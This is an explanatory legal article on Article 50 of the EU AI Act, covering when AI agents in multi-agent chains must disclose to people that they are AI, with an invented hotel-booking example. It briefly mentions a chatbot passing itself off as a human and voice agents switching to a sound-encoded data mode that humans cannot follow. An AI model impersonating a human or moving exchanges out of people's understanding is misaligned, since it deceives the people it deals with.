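# Article 50 of the EU AI Act when AI agents deal with other agents: who must be told, and by whom

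## What does Article 50 require, and of whom?

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or viewing certain kinds of AI-generated content. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets common rules for selling and using AI in the European Union. It sorts AI systems by risk, and Article 50 covers those whose risk is that people may not realize AI is involved.

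Article 50 is harder to apply to AI agents than to the familiar case of chatbots. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, making bookings or calling other software. Agents can pass work to one another, so a task may go through several of them, belonging to several companies, before a person sees any result. Article 50 protects only natural persons, the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies or machines. We therefore need to work out whether exchanges between agents trigger any duty, and which company must act once a person comes into the chain.

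### The four duties

Article 50 contains four duties, two for the companies that make AI systems (providers) and two for those that use them (deployers). The table follows the overview in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) ("the Guidelines").

| Duty | Who owes it | What it covers | What the company must do | Exceptions |
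|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, Article 50(1) | Provider | AI systems that interact directly with natural persons | Design the system so that these persons learn they are interacting with an AI system | The AI is obvious; or the law authorises the system for fighting crime, unless the public can use it to report an offence |
| Mark, Article 50(2) | Provider | AI systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text | Put a machine-readable sign in the output and make the output detectable as AI-made | The system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input; or the law authorises it for fighting crime |
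| Information on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | Deployer | Systems that infer people's emotions or sort people by biometric data | Inform the people exposed that the system is operating | The law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime |
| Label, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Deep fakes, and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content | The law authorises the system for fighting crime; for text, human review or editorial control together with editorial responsibility. Artistic, satirical and similar deep fakes need only a lighter disclosure |

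Article 50(3) matters little for agents that book rooms or buy goods, and nothing below turns on it.

The notice requirement applies to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. No notice is required where the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission calls for a narrow reading of this exception in its Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, because the exception deprives people of information. El Español's *Etiquetar la IA* (2026), a practical guide for technology companies, gives a coding assistant for developers and an internal tool for trained staff as examples that fit the exception. According to the guide, a customer-service chatbot does not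 fit if its answers could pass for a human's, and this is the most common situation.

Providers embed marks for software to read, whereas labels are for people to see or hear. A deployer who publishes a deep fake therefore cannot simply rely on the provider's mark, as the European Commission points out. The Commission's *Recital 134* page defines a deep fake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has generated or altered, that noticeably resembles an existing person, thing, place, organisation or event, and that someone would mistake for genuine.

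Several of these duties can apply to a single system. If a chatbot produces pictures during a conversation, its provider may have to both give notice and mark the pictures. If one of the pictures is a deep fake, the deployer may also have to label it, so two companies would have duties arising from the same exchange.

Under Article 50(5), people must have the information by the time they first deal with the system or come across its output. The information must be clear and distinguishable, and it must meet any accessibility rules that apply. Providers may otherwise choose how to give the notice, but they must take children, the elderly and people with disabilities into account if the system is likely to deal with them. *Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, lists three common formulas that the Commission considers insufficient: a general statement that a website's services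 use AI, a reference to an "assistant", and a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots).

The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, give the reasons for these rules. They create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 132, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 132* page, refers to "specific risks of impersonation or deception" from systems that interact with people or generate content, whether or not the Act also classes those systems as high-risk. A person who knows that the other party is an AI system can decide how to interpret its output and how far to trust it. Recital 133 covers marking and addresses the risks of synthetic content in large quantities, which the European Commission lists as misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation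 and consumer deception. Recital 134 describes the label as an addition to the provider's technical measures and says it should not impede free expression or the arts. Each of these harms falls on people or the societies they live in, and a message that only software reads does not easily fit any of the descriptions.

### Providers, deployers and agents

Article 3(3) of the Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. An organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use and runs it under its own name is therefore a provider. So is a company that modifies another firm's generative system, for instance by training it on new data, and puts the result into service under its own name. The first firm stays responsible for the original.

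Under Article 3(4), a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission takes "authority" to mean responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used, which does not require technical control. An advertising agency that uses an image generator is a deployer, but the designers it employs are not separate deployers. A client that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer either. Platforms and broadcasters that only transmit what others have made are also not deployers, though the Commission encourages them to keep marks and labels intact. A company can be both a provider and a deployer, for example if it builds its own image generator and publishes deep fakes made with it.

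Some people and products fall outside Article 50. A student who has an AI system write homework does not have to label it, because the use is personal, but the system's provider must still mark the output. Researchers who build a talking system solely to test whether people can tell it from a human need not disclose that it is an AI, at least until someone puts the same system to another use. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the trained components on which other firms build products, have no express duty under Article 50 in that capacity, because the article applies to finished systems. Open-source licensing does not exempt a system that Article 50 covers.

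Article 50(1) requires the provider to design the system so that it gives the notice. The provider must meet this duty by the time the system goes on the market or into service. The European Commission expects providers to build the means of informing people into the system, so that the notice appears during operation, throughout the system's life, "irrespective of who the deployers or other users of the system are". According to *Transparency obligations*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, companies have to take some of the Article 50 duties into account while they develop the system.

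Suppose a shop buys a chatbot and runs it unmodified, under the developer's name. If the chatbot passes itself off as a human member of staff, the developer has breached Article 50(1). The shop may have broken consumer or data protection law, but Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. The duty to label content does fall on the deployer, because it depends on what someone decides to publish, which the provider of a general image generator can hardly know in advance.

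Article 50 has no separate category for agents. Springlex's *Article 50 Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* includes a definition alongside the article, under which an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An agent that negotiates a price by e-mail meets that definition, so its provider has the same duties as the provider of a chatbot. The European Commission addresses agents by name in the Guidelines, and its examples include bookings, correspondence, contracts and purchases.

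Engineers also use their own terms for the parts of a chain. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands parts of it to other agents, called subagents. The person-facing agent is the one whose messages a natural person receives, and the principal is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. None of these terms is a legal role. An orchestrator and its subagent may have the same provider or different ones, and who the provider and deployer of each agent are depends on the facts of the case.

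### Dates

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to give providers of generative systems already on the market before that day until 2 December 2026 to introduce marks. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) gives the same deadline. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). There was no similar extension for notices, so a provider whose agent was on sale in July had to have its notice working by 2 August. Deployers need not label content that they generated before 2 August. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

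### The Guidelines and the Code

Two further documents explain how to comply, and neither is law. The Guidelines are the European Commission's interpretation of Article 50, which the Act instructs it to issue. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in their fifth paragraph. They still carry weight in practice. William Fry's *Part 1*, a commentary on the draft Guidelines, predicts that national authorities and the Commission's AI Office will follow them closely and will need to justify any departure.

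The Commission published a draft of the Guidelines on 8 May 2026 and the final text on 20 July, but at that point it had approved only the content. The covering document, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), said that the Guidelines would be formally adopted once translations were ready and would apply only from then. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page, last updated on 5 November, now offers the text in 23 languages. According to Jones Walker, the Guidelines appeared on 12 November as C/2026/6005 in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legal acts. Article 50 had by then been binding for more than three months. The phrases about agents that Jones Walker quotes from the November version match the July text word for word.

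The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in June 2026, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use its measures to show that they comply with the rules on marks and labels. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed the code as adequate for that purpose. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) cautions that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information.

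The Code does not cover notices. For Article 50(1), the European Commission leaves providers to decide which measures are adequate, taking the Guidelines into account. A company that builds agents therefore has an approved set of measures for marking the pictures its agents make, but to decide when those agents must identify themselves, it has only one sentence of law and the non-binding Guidelines.

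### A hotel booking in five steps

The following case is invented, but each of its parts is an ordinary piece of business.

1. Ana, a consumer in Lisbon, asks a travel assistant from company P to book her a hotel room.
2. The assistant hands the negotiation to a subagent from company N, which is established outside the EU.
3. The subagent writes to a hotel's booking agent. Company B provides that agent, and hotel H deploys it.
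4. The booking agent forwards one question to Marek, a receptionist, who answers the subagent.
5. The assistant gives Ana a written summary of the booking and a generated picture of the room.

P's assistant is the orchestrator in this chain and the person-facing agent for Ana, who has no contact with N's or B's agents. Marek receives the question through B's agent, but his answer goes to N's subagent. He never deals with Ana's assistant. The exchanges between the assistant and the subagent in step 2, and between the subagent and the booking agent in step 3, involve only software. Three companies provide the agents. The hotel provides none, but it employs Marek, the only person who takes part in the negotiation.

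## Must an agent that talks only to other agents say that it is an AI?

An agent that exchanges messages only with other software does not have to give a notice if none of its output is for a person. Article 50(1) obliges providers to inform natural persons, and an exchange between two agents doesn't involve any. The hard cases are those in which one agent writes something for a person and another agent delivers it. The European Commission deals with chains of agents in paragraphs 30 and 31 of the Guidelines, but the two paragraphs are not easy to reconcile.

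### The four elements of Article 50(1)

According to paragraph 30, Article 50(1) applies only when four elements are all present: the system must be (1) an AI system (2) intended to interact (3) directly (4) with natural persons. We can check each element against steps 2 and 3 of the hotel booking, in which only agents take part.

The agents in both steps count as AI systems if they infer their outputs from what they receive. The European Commission excludes simple automatic replies, such as out-of-office e-mails and rule-based quick answers. If B's booking agent only looked up a date in a table and returned the matching rate, B would not have to give notice, even to a human guest. An agent that weighs an offer and replies with a counter-offer does more than look up an answer.

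To interact, a system must be capable of a two-way exchange of information or actions with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". People must be able to give it input by text, voice or physical action, and it must be able to respond in context. One prompt and one reply are enough, and the AI may start the exchange. A face-recognition gate that only collects data does not interact with anyone, nor does a spam filter that only takes in one-time feedback. The exchanges in steps 2 and 3 do not satisfy the element, because the system must interact with people and neither exchange has a human participant. This is so even though the agents respond to each other's dates, budgets and offers, perhaps in ordinary English.

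A provider's intention may be hard to establish when customers can put its agent to many uses. In paragraph 31, the European Commission instead covers agents that are "capable of interacting" with people. If N's subagent can only exchange data with booking software through a fixed technical interface, it is neither intended nor able to interact with people. If it can also write e-mails to hotels and process the replies, it is capable of interacting with people, even if N expected only software to read the e-mails.

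The interaction must also be direct. This typically means real-time or near real-time contact, and systems that write and send messages to people also count. Ana has no contact with N's subagent in step 2, and in step 3 two other agents are between her and the hotel's booking agent. How fast the agents answer each other is irrelevant, because directness concerns the link between a system and a person.

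The natural person may be a professional, a private user or somebody who uses the system on another's behalf. Hotel H is not a natural person, but paragraph 31 explicitly includes humans who act for a company, so Marek qualifies when he answers for the hotel in step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 therefore do not require a notice. N's subagent may still need one, because Article 50(1) governs how a provider designs a system, and the same subagent receives Marek's answer. If it does, N must build in a notice for people in Marek's position. N does not have to make the subagent tell the booking agent that it is an AI, although that may be the simplest design if N cannot tell who will read a message.

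### The exclusion for calls between machines

The European Commission's final Guidelines confirm this under the fourth element, where they expressly exclude "backend machine-to-machine calls between AI systems (including AI agents)" from Article 50(1) if the outputs are not intended to reach a natural person. Two similar exclusions cover AI in closed physical settings, such as industrial machinery, and virtual environments in which people have no direct contact with the system.

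Only some of the messages in the booking meet the condition. When the subagent asks which rooms are free on a given night, the answer is meant only for the subagent. The subagent also doesn't pass on offers it rejects. But the assistant includes the price and cancellation terms that the two agents agree on in its summary for Ana.

Whether those terms defeat the exclusion depends on what it means for an output to reach a person, which paragraph 30 does not define. It makes more sense to ask whether the agent produced the output for a person to read than whether the output affects something a person eventually reads. Almost every call that serves a customer has such an effect, so the second test would leave the exclusion covering very little. Suppose B's booking agent returns a room rate as a number in a data field, and the assistant later includes that number in a sentence to Ana. Under the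 first test, the exclusion would still cover B's output, because the agent did not produce it for a person to read. The exclusion would not cover a paragraph about the hotel that N's subagent writes for Ana, even if the assistant passes it on.

Because the condition refers to intention, accidental readers should not matter much. An engineer at N who goes through the subagent's logs after a failed booking will see messages that were never for her, and her reading them should not bring the earlier calls within Article 50(1). (The exclusion for marks has its own wording.)

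A smaller doubt is whether "backend" covers a negotiation between a traveller's agent and a hotel's agent. Engineers usually use the word for the parts of a service that customers never see, and this negotiation is between separate businesses. But the wording doesn't limit the exclusion to calls within one company. Even if step 3 were not a backend call, it would still involve no natural person.

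### When one agent writes for a person and another delivers

Suppose N's subagent writes a paragraph for Ana on why it chose this hotel, and the assistant includes that paragraph in the summary in step 5. The exclusion does not apply, because the paragraph is for a person. But N may still not owe Ana a notice, because the duty applies only if the system has all four elements, and directness is doubtful here.

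In paragraph 30 the European Commission excludes "indirect or mediated" interaction, where someone sees AI output without dealing directly with the system. Its two examples are service staff who use AI to help them communicate with customers, and AI output that "another person" disseminates. Neither example involves delivery by another agent, but the exclusion seems to cover that too. The examples only illustrate a general rule, and the rule describes Ana's position, since she sees the output of N's subagent but has no way of dealing with the subagent. We find this reading more convincing than the view that only a human intermediary makes an interaction indirect, which would mean that the subagent deals directly with Ana through the assistant.

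The reason for exempting AI outputs relayed by humans also applies in part when an agent relays them. In a service that mixes human and AI content, the AI outputs need no disclosure if humans have properly reviewed and sent them "as the main interlocutors", because those humans have taken over the conversation. The assistant in step 5 does much the same, since it decides what to include and Ana's questions go back to it. Ana still gets her notice, because the assistant is itself an AI system and P must design it to identify itself.

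The answer changes if only a channel sits between the agent and the person. The European Commission accepts that people can interact with a system through online interfaces, by phone or by e-mail. If N's subagent sent its paragraph to Ana through ordinary messaging software and could process her reply, it would interact directly with her. The messaging software is not an AI system and needs no notice, so treating it as the other party would leave Ana uninformed. An agent that forwards a text unchanged falls between these cases, and paragraph 30 contains no test for it.

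### Two readings of paragraph 31

Paragraph 31 has one sentence on chains of agents, which can be read in two ways. The European Commission first states that agents must disclose their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they act. It then says that this includes cases where agents "are capable of interacting in complex multi-agent architectures" with other agents that "directly interact with the natural persons".

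On the narrow reading, the sentence means that an agent dealing with a person must disclose that it is an AI even when it is part of a chain, so P's assistant must tell Ana even if N's subagent did most of the task. On the broad reading, the agents behind the assistant must also disclose that they are AIs, so N would have to notify Ana even though its subagent never contacts her.

The grammar supports the broad reading. The subject of the sentence is the agents that interact with other agents, and only those other agents are in direct contact with people. Taken literally, the sentence extends the duty to N's subagent. On the narrow reading, the sentence seems unnecessary, because Article 50(1) would cover P's assistant without it, though it may be there to stop P from arguing that the content came from somebody else's agent and that its own assistant only passed it on.

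The main obstacle to the broad reading is the word "directly" in Article 50(1), a condition the Commission can interpret but not remove. In any ordinary sense of the word, an agent that reaches people only through another agent does not interact with them directly. Even the disputed sentence uses "directly" only for the agents that deal with people.

Recital 132 supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. It addresses deception, and Ana knows that her counterpart is not human once the assistant has identified itself as an AI. A second notice about N's subagent would mostly show her how the service is organised.

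The broad reading could prevent one mistake. If Ana reads in the summary that the hotel agreed to a late arrival, she may think that a member of staff agreed, when only the booking agent did, and trust the promise more than she should. Under the broad reading, the booking agent would also have to disclose that it is an AI. This is probably the best argument from purpose for that reading, but a recital cannot extend Article 50(1) to systems with which Ana does not interact directly.

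The examples in the Guidelines support the narrow reading more clearly. The European Commission lists agents "capable of directly interacting with natural persons" as in scope, and adds in brackets that these include agents in multi-agent architectures. An agent that works with other agents must therefore still be capable of interacting directly with people. The Commission lists backend decision-support systems as out of scope if users see their output but cannot interact with them. N's subagent is in much the same position in relation to Ana. Single-turn route planners are also out of scope, although people read the routes, so producing output that reaches a person is evidently not enough to bring a system into scope.

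It is also hard to see how N could comply with the broader duty, since its subagent has no channel to Ana. The subagent could attach a machine-readable flag to its output, but under paragraph 38 a sign that users cannot perceive is not enough notice. It could write a disclosure into the text, but the assistant might drop it. If six subagents had contributed to the summary, Ana could face seven notices about one booking, and the Commission warns in paragraph 39 that people may become so used to disclosures that they stop noticing them.

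The end of paragraph 31 suggests a more workable arrangement. An agent should disclose itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, including when it relies on outputs from other AI systems. The European Commission thus considered agents further back in the chain and assigned this disclosure to the agent that uses their output. But that agent need only disclose itself, so the sentence does not require P's assistant to tell Ana that N's subagent exists.

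The narrow reading is therefore more convincing, even though the grammar counts against it. But N is not fully exempt under it, because Marek's answer in step 4 goes to N's subagent. The Commission counts AI content that elicits a human response as a possible form of interaction, so the subagent has an exchange with Marek, even though half of it passes through another agent. The subagent is behind the scenes for Ana, but that does not make it behind the scenes for Marek. How N and B share the task of informing him is a separate question.

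### From the May draft to the July text

Much of the wording on agents is new. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026) had a shorter paragraph on agents, and it did not mention exchanges between them under Article 50(1).

| Point | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in scope | Agents designed to interact with the persons instructing them "and potentially with other natural persons" | Agents capable of interacting with the persons instructing them or with other natural persons |
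| Calls between machines | No express exclusion; closed environments without direct contact with people are out of scope | Backend calls between AI systems are also out of scope, if their outputs are not for people |
| Chains of agents | Nothing | The disputed sentence on multi-agent architectures |
| Reliance on other AI systems | Nothing | The agent should disclose itself to the person instructing it |
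| Principal | No duty to name the principal | The agent must disclose on whose behalf it acts |
| Example of systems in scope | "coding agents and other agentic AI systems" | Coding agents and other agents capable of interacting directly with people, including in multi-agent architectures |

The change from "and potentially" to "or" affects subagents. N's subagent takes its instructions from P's assistant, so no person instructs it directly. Under the draft, N could have argued that this put its subagent out of scope, even if it contacted other people. The final wording rules out that argument because contact with Marek is enough. The law firm Covington had already used "or" in its summary of the draft, describing agents as in scope if designed to interact with those instructing them or with other natural persons.

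The new example is further evidence for the narrow reading. The draft referred to agentic systems in general. When the Commission added multi-agent architectures to the example, it also added the requirement that the agent be capable of interacting directly. It would probably not have added that limit if it had wanted to cover every agent in a chain.

Two industry bodies raised the issue before the consultation closed on 3 June. In its response, *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026), ACT, a trade association for small technology developers, asked the Commission to make clear that agents need to disclose themselves only when they interact with a natural person, not with other software. The Commission granted most of this request in the final text, but the exclusion depends on where the output is supposed to go as well as on who is at the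 other end of the exchange.

AFME's *Consultation Response* (2026), from an association of banks active in Europe's financial markets, raised a harder question. If one agent in a multi-agent system generates text that a person eventually sees, does the duty apply to the intermediate output, the final output or both? AFME also asked whether one disclosure is enough for the whole system. It raised these points under the rules on marks, but also cited the draft's paragraph on agents and notices. The sentence on multi-agent architectures may be meant to answer such questions, but the two readings give different answers, so AFME's members would still have much the same uncertainty about notices.

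The legislature has not gone further. Conventus Law's commentary on the draft reports that the Commission considered adding concepts for agents through the Digital Omnibus and decided against it. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out, the adopted Omnibus does mention agentic AI once, in a new annex, as an example under one of the codes that define which systems a conformity-assessment body may examine. The paper does not regard this as a legal definition, and the mention does not support a wider duty under Article 50(1).

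### How others read the passage

None of the published summaries discussed here explicitly adopts either reading. The wording closest to the broad reading is in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, which says that agents must disclose themselves "including as part of multi-agent architecture". On its own, this phrase covers every agent in a chain. But the firm uses it to explain a duty that it has just limited to systems intended to interact directly with people, so it may not have meant to include agents that talk only to other agents.

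One passage in Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) is compatible with either reading. It applies the duty "including where multi-agent architectures are used", which sounds equally broad, but it is already confined to agents capable of interacting with natural persons. The firm presents the guidance on agents as an addition to the draft. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* says the Guidelines give Article 50(1) a "decisively agentic reading", but it leaves out the sentence on chains.

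The *EU AI Act Update* from the law firm Stephenson Harwood contains a different simplification. It describes the fourth element as interaction with a natural person and "not a backend machine-to-machine call", and omits the condition about outputs. A provider who relied on that summary might conclude that every call between agents is exempt, including one in which a subagent writes a message for a person. In that case, the provider would still have to check whether the interaction is direct to know whether it owes a notice.

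Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a commentary on the May draft, is more helpful on directness. It summarises the rule as excluding interaction in which a user "merely receives AI outputs". The summary does not distinguish between outputs delivered by a human and those delivered by another agent, so it favours the narrow reading, although it predates the disputed sentence.

Regulators' views will matter more in practice. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's guidance for providers, *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, lists the four elements and adds that agents capable of interacting with natural persons are interactive AI systems. It does not deal with exchanges between agents or with chains. The guidance is consistent with the narrow reading but does not commit AKOS to it.

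Scholars have paid more attention to what an agent does than to its place in a chain. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written in April before the draft came out, names transparency across "multi-party action chains" as a challenge specific to agents. It advises providers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. For N, such an inventory would show that its subagent can end up in an exchange with hotel staff, which a diagram of the chain might not show. It would also list Ana as an affected person, but that is not enough under Article 50(1), which requires direct interaction.

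Syed and colleagues read the final Guidelines as extending the duty to systems that interact with a person while performing some other task, such as an agent that corresponds or negotiates for its user. They consider such agents in scope "by interpretation", since no provision addresses agents as such. On their reading, the duty still applies only if there is a person on the other side of the interaction. The broad reading of paragraph 31 would extend the duty further, to agents that have no such contact.

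## What must an agent do when it cannot tell whether a person is on the other side?

An agent should identify itself as an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, even if the other side turns out to be software. Paragraph 31 of the European Commission's Guidelines gives this rule for providers who cannot reliably determine, before an agent goes on the market, whether it will interact directly with people. N is such a provider because its subagent writes to hotels, some of which answer with software, some with staff and some, like hotel H, with both.

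### What "reasonably likely" requires

Providers in N's position should design the agent "at the architecture level" to disclose that it is an AI, and should also instruct it to do so. The Guidelines do not explain the difference. An instruction is normally text the provider gives the underlying model, while the architecture includes the ordinary software around the model, such as a template for outgoing e-mails.

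The test applies to each situation where the agent works. N's subagent can therefore query a room database without a notice but still need one in its e-mails. People who act for a company count too, so N cannot avoid the notice by arguing that its subagent deals only with businesses.

The Commission gives no figure for how likely contact has to be. The rule covers situations where it is "reasonably likely that the agent may interact" with a person. The words "reasonably likely" and "may" together point to a low threshold, but a bare possibility is not enough. *Show your work* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, words the rule more broadly, as covering "every situation where such interaction is possible". Suppose a hotel's technician could, in an emergency, open a queue of structured booking requests and answer them by hand. N would have to add a notice to every request under DLA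 Piper's wording, but not under paragraph 31, because nobody expects the technician to do this. A cautious company might still prefer the broader version because it would not have to estimate how likely contact is.

An agent's line of business does not reliably show how likely it is to deal with a person. Nannini and colleagues list the rules that each category of agent triggers. They include Article 50 for customer-service agents and for sales agents, which write to customers, but not for finance agents, even though these process invoices and have access to e-mail. If a finance agent queries an invoice and a supplier's clerk replies, the agent's provider is in the same position as N.

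### Inboxes, forms, phone lines and handovers

Suppose N's subagent e-mails a hotel's general reservations address. N cannot tell whether software or a receptionist will handle the message, but hotel staff commonly read such inboxes, so contact with a person is reasonably likely. An AI label at the top of the e-mail, one of the Commission's examples of a notice, would work here. A line at the bottom, below the signature and confidentiality warning, probably would not, because information that people can easily overlook is not "clear and distinguishable".

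A web form that somebody reads later is a harder case. Suppose the subagent writes in the special requests box that Ana will arrive after midnight, and a member of staff reads it the next day. Article 50(1) applies only to a two-way exchange, so the answer depends largely on where a reply would go. If the form gives Ana's e-mail address, the member of staff sees the subagent's output but cannot reply to the subagent, and N probably owes no notice. If the form gives an address that the subagent monitors, an exchange is possible. The delay alone does not seem to rule out direct interaction, which is typically but not necessarily close to real time. The disclosure would then have to go in the special requests box, where the member of staff will read it.

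On a phone call, the agent has to speak before it has much evidence of whether a person has answered. The Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement at the start of the call. A distinctive tone can help, particularly for visually impaired people, but is not enough by itself. If a voice system answers and then transfers the call to a person, the agent should identify itself again, because that person did not hear the first statement.

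The same problem arises in step 4 of the hotel booking, when a person joins a conversation between machines halfway through. According to paragraph 143, the "first interaction" in Article 50(5) includes the first interaction of every later person, so the deadline runs separately for each person. N's subagent may have identified itself to the booking agent in its opening message, but Marek joins later and sees only the question that the booking agent forwards. N cannot foresee when a hotel's software will bring in a member of staff, but it can put a short disclosure in every message that contains a question. A forwarded question will then include the disclosure unless the hotel's software removes it.

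Marek may be well aware that the booking agent on his screen is an AI, because he works with it every day, but he can't infer from this who or what is on the guest's side. A question about a late check-in could come from a guest, a human travel agent or a machine. Under paragraph 35, people must learn that their "interacting counterpart" is not human, and the counterpart that receives Marek's answer is N's subagent. Knowing this could affect how he answers, because a human guest would probably take "should be fine" as a hope, whereas the subagent might record it as a confirmed late check-in.

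### What counts as a notice

Providers can give the notice in text, speech or visual symbols, and the European Commission recommends combining them as good practice. Paragraph 38 lists methods that are insufficient on their own, including disclosure in terms and conditions, web addresses or documentation.

The same list includes machine-readable signals that users cannot perceive. Otherwise, a provider could comply by adding a hidden tag to every message. B's software would process the tag, but Marek would never see it. The tag may still be a proper mark under Article 50(2).

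Paragraph 36 complicates this slightly, because it lists "AI identifiers, and credentials" among its examples of ways to inform people. These are digital proofs of an agent's identity, which may also name its principal. The two paragraphs are compatible if a credential counts only when the person's software displays it in a form the person can understand. N does not control the hotel's software, so relying on a credential alone would be risky for N.

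In most cases, one prominent notice before the first interaction is enough. Paragraph 40 says that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier contexts:

- dealings with vulnerable people, such as children or the elderly;
- long exchanges in sensitive or immersive settings;
- services in which people are more easily misled, such as financial, legal or health advice and complaints handling;
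- AI companions and other systems to which people may become attached;
- situations in which people need to stay aware of what an agent is doing and keep control of it.

A short exchange about a hotel room falls under none of the first four. The last could apply more readily to Ana, who has authorized an agent to commit her money, than to Marek, who answers a single question.

Paragraph 40 also sets out two duties that apply in every context. The system must disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or the origin of the interaction, and whenever the exchange suggests that the person is likely to be confused. If Marek writes that he looks forward to welcoming the subagent on Friday, he evidently thinks it is the guest, and the subagent should correct him even though he has not asked.

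### When the AI is obvious

N needs no notice if it is obvious that the other party is an AI, but N would have to show this. Under paragraphs 42 to 45, the provider first identifies the audience, including people outside the target group whom the system can foreseeably reach. It then asks what an average member of that audience would notice in the circumstances, a standard taken from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The exception applies only where there is "almost no doubt left".

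The Commission points out that people can know that chatbots and agents exist without recognising one when they meet it, so even a well-known technology may not be obvious under this test. Fluent writing, a human-sounding voice or a profile picture of a person all make it harder for the provider to argue that the AI is obvious. If the general public can use the system, including vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious, the provider cannot rely on the exception at all. The examples that qualify are narrow and include diagnostic tools for trained health professionals, AI in home appliances that only helps to operate the appliance, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, provided that every player can tell.

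B has a reasonable case that the exception covers its booking agent when it deals with Marek. He uses the agent for internal purposes, and if the hotel has trained him properly, he resembles the trained staff in one of the Commission's examples. N's case is much weaker. Its audience are also professionals, which helps, but reservation staff hear from human guests and human travel agents all day, so a well-written question about check-in times gives them no reason to suspect a machine.

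### How agents can recognise each other

A provider can reduce the uncertainty if agents identify themselves to each other in a form that software can check. One method is the agent card of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a set of rules by which agents from different companies exchange tasks. Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, reports that more than 150 organisations support it. An agent's owner publishes the card as a file at a fixed location on its website. The card contains technical details such as security requirements, and can include a digital signature. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a technical article from a software vendor, explains that the signature helps other software verify who issued the card and that nobody has altered it.

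If hotel H's website has such a card, N's subagent can tell before its first message that the hotel uses an agent. But the card doesn't show whether a person will join later. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A does not describe what an agent calls on inside its own process. A question to Marek is one of those internal calls.

Signed web requests work in the opposite direction, because they identify the sender to the recipient. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol in which automated programs attach a cryptographic signature to their requests to websites. The website's server uses an extra line in the request to find the sender's public key, then checks the signature with that key. The document, by Meunier and Major of Cloudflare and Google, was still a working group draft in September 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force,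 which writes many of the internet's technical standards. If N's subagent signed its requests, B's software would have reliable evidence that the sender was a machine and could show Marek a visible label. Without that label, the signature would be one of the hidden signals that paragraph 38 treats as insufficient.

Agents can also identify themselves in ordinary speech. At a London hackathon in February 2025, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko demonstrated GibberLink, which lets two voice agents switch from English to data sent as sound. In *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, ElevenLabs, which hosted the event, describes a call much like step 3 of the hotel booking. The developers instructed one agent to find a hotel room for a wedding and the other to act as the hotel's booking system. They told both to switch if they believed the other side was an AI, but didn't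 tell either agent that the other was one. The caller said it was an agent, the booking agent proposed the switch, and the two continued in tones that sounded like an old modem.

According to *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, an agent could switch out of speech only if it had recognised the other side as an AI and the other side had confirmed the change. In the demonstration, the agent recognised the other AI because it said in plain English that it was one, not by analysing its voice. If a human receptionist had answered the phone, the same sentence would have served as notice that the caller was an AI. A receptionist who joined after the switch would have heard only noise, so an agent that uses such a mode needs to be able to return to speech and then disclose again that it is an AI.

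### How many agents identify themselves?

Few agents used these methods at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents chosen from 95 candidates. Twelve were chat applications with agentic tools, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers worked from public documents up to 31 December 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies provided substantive comments.

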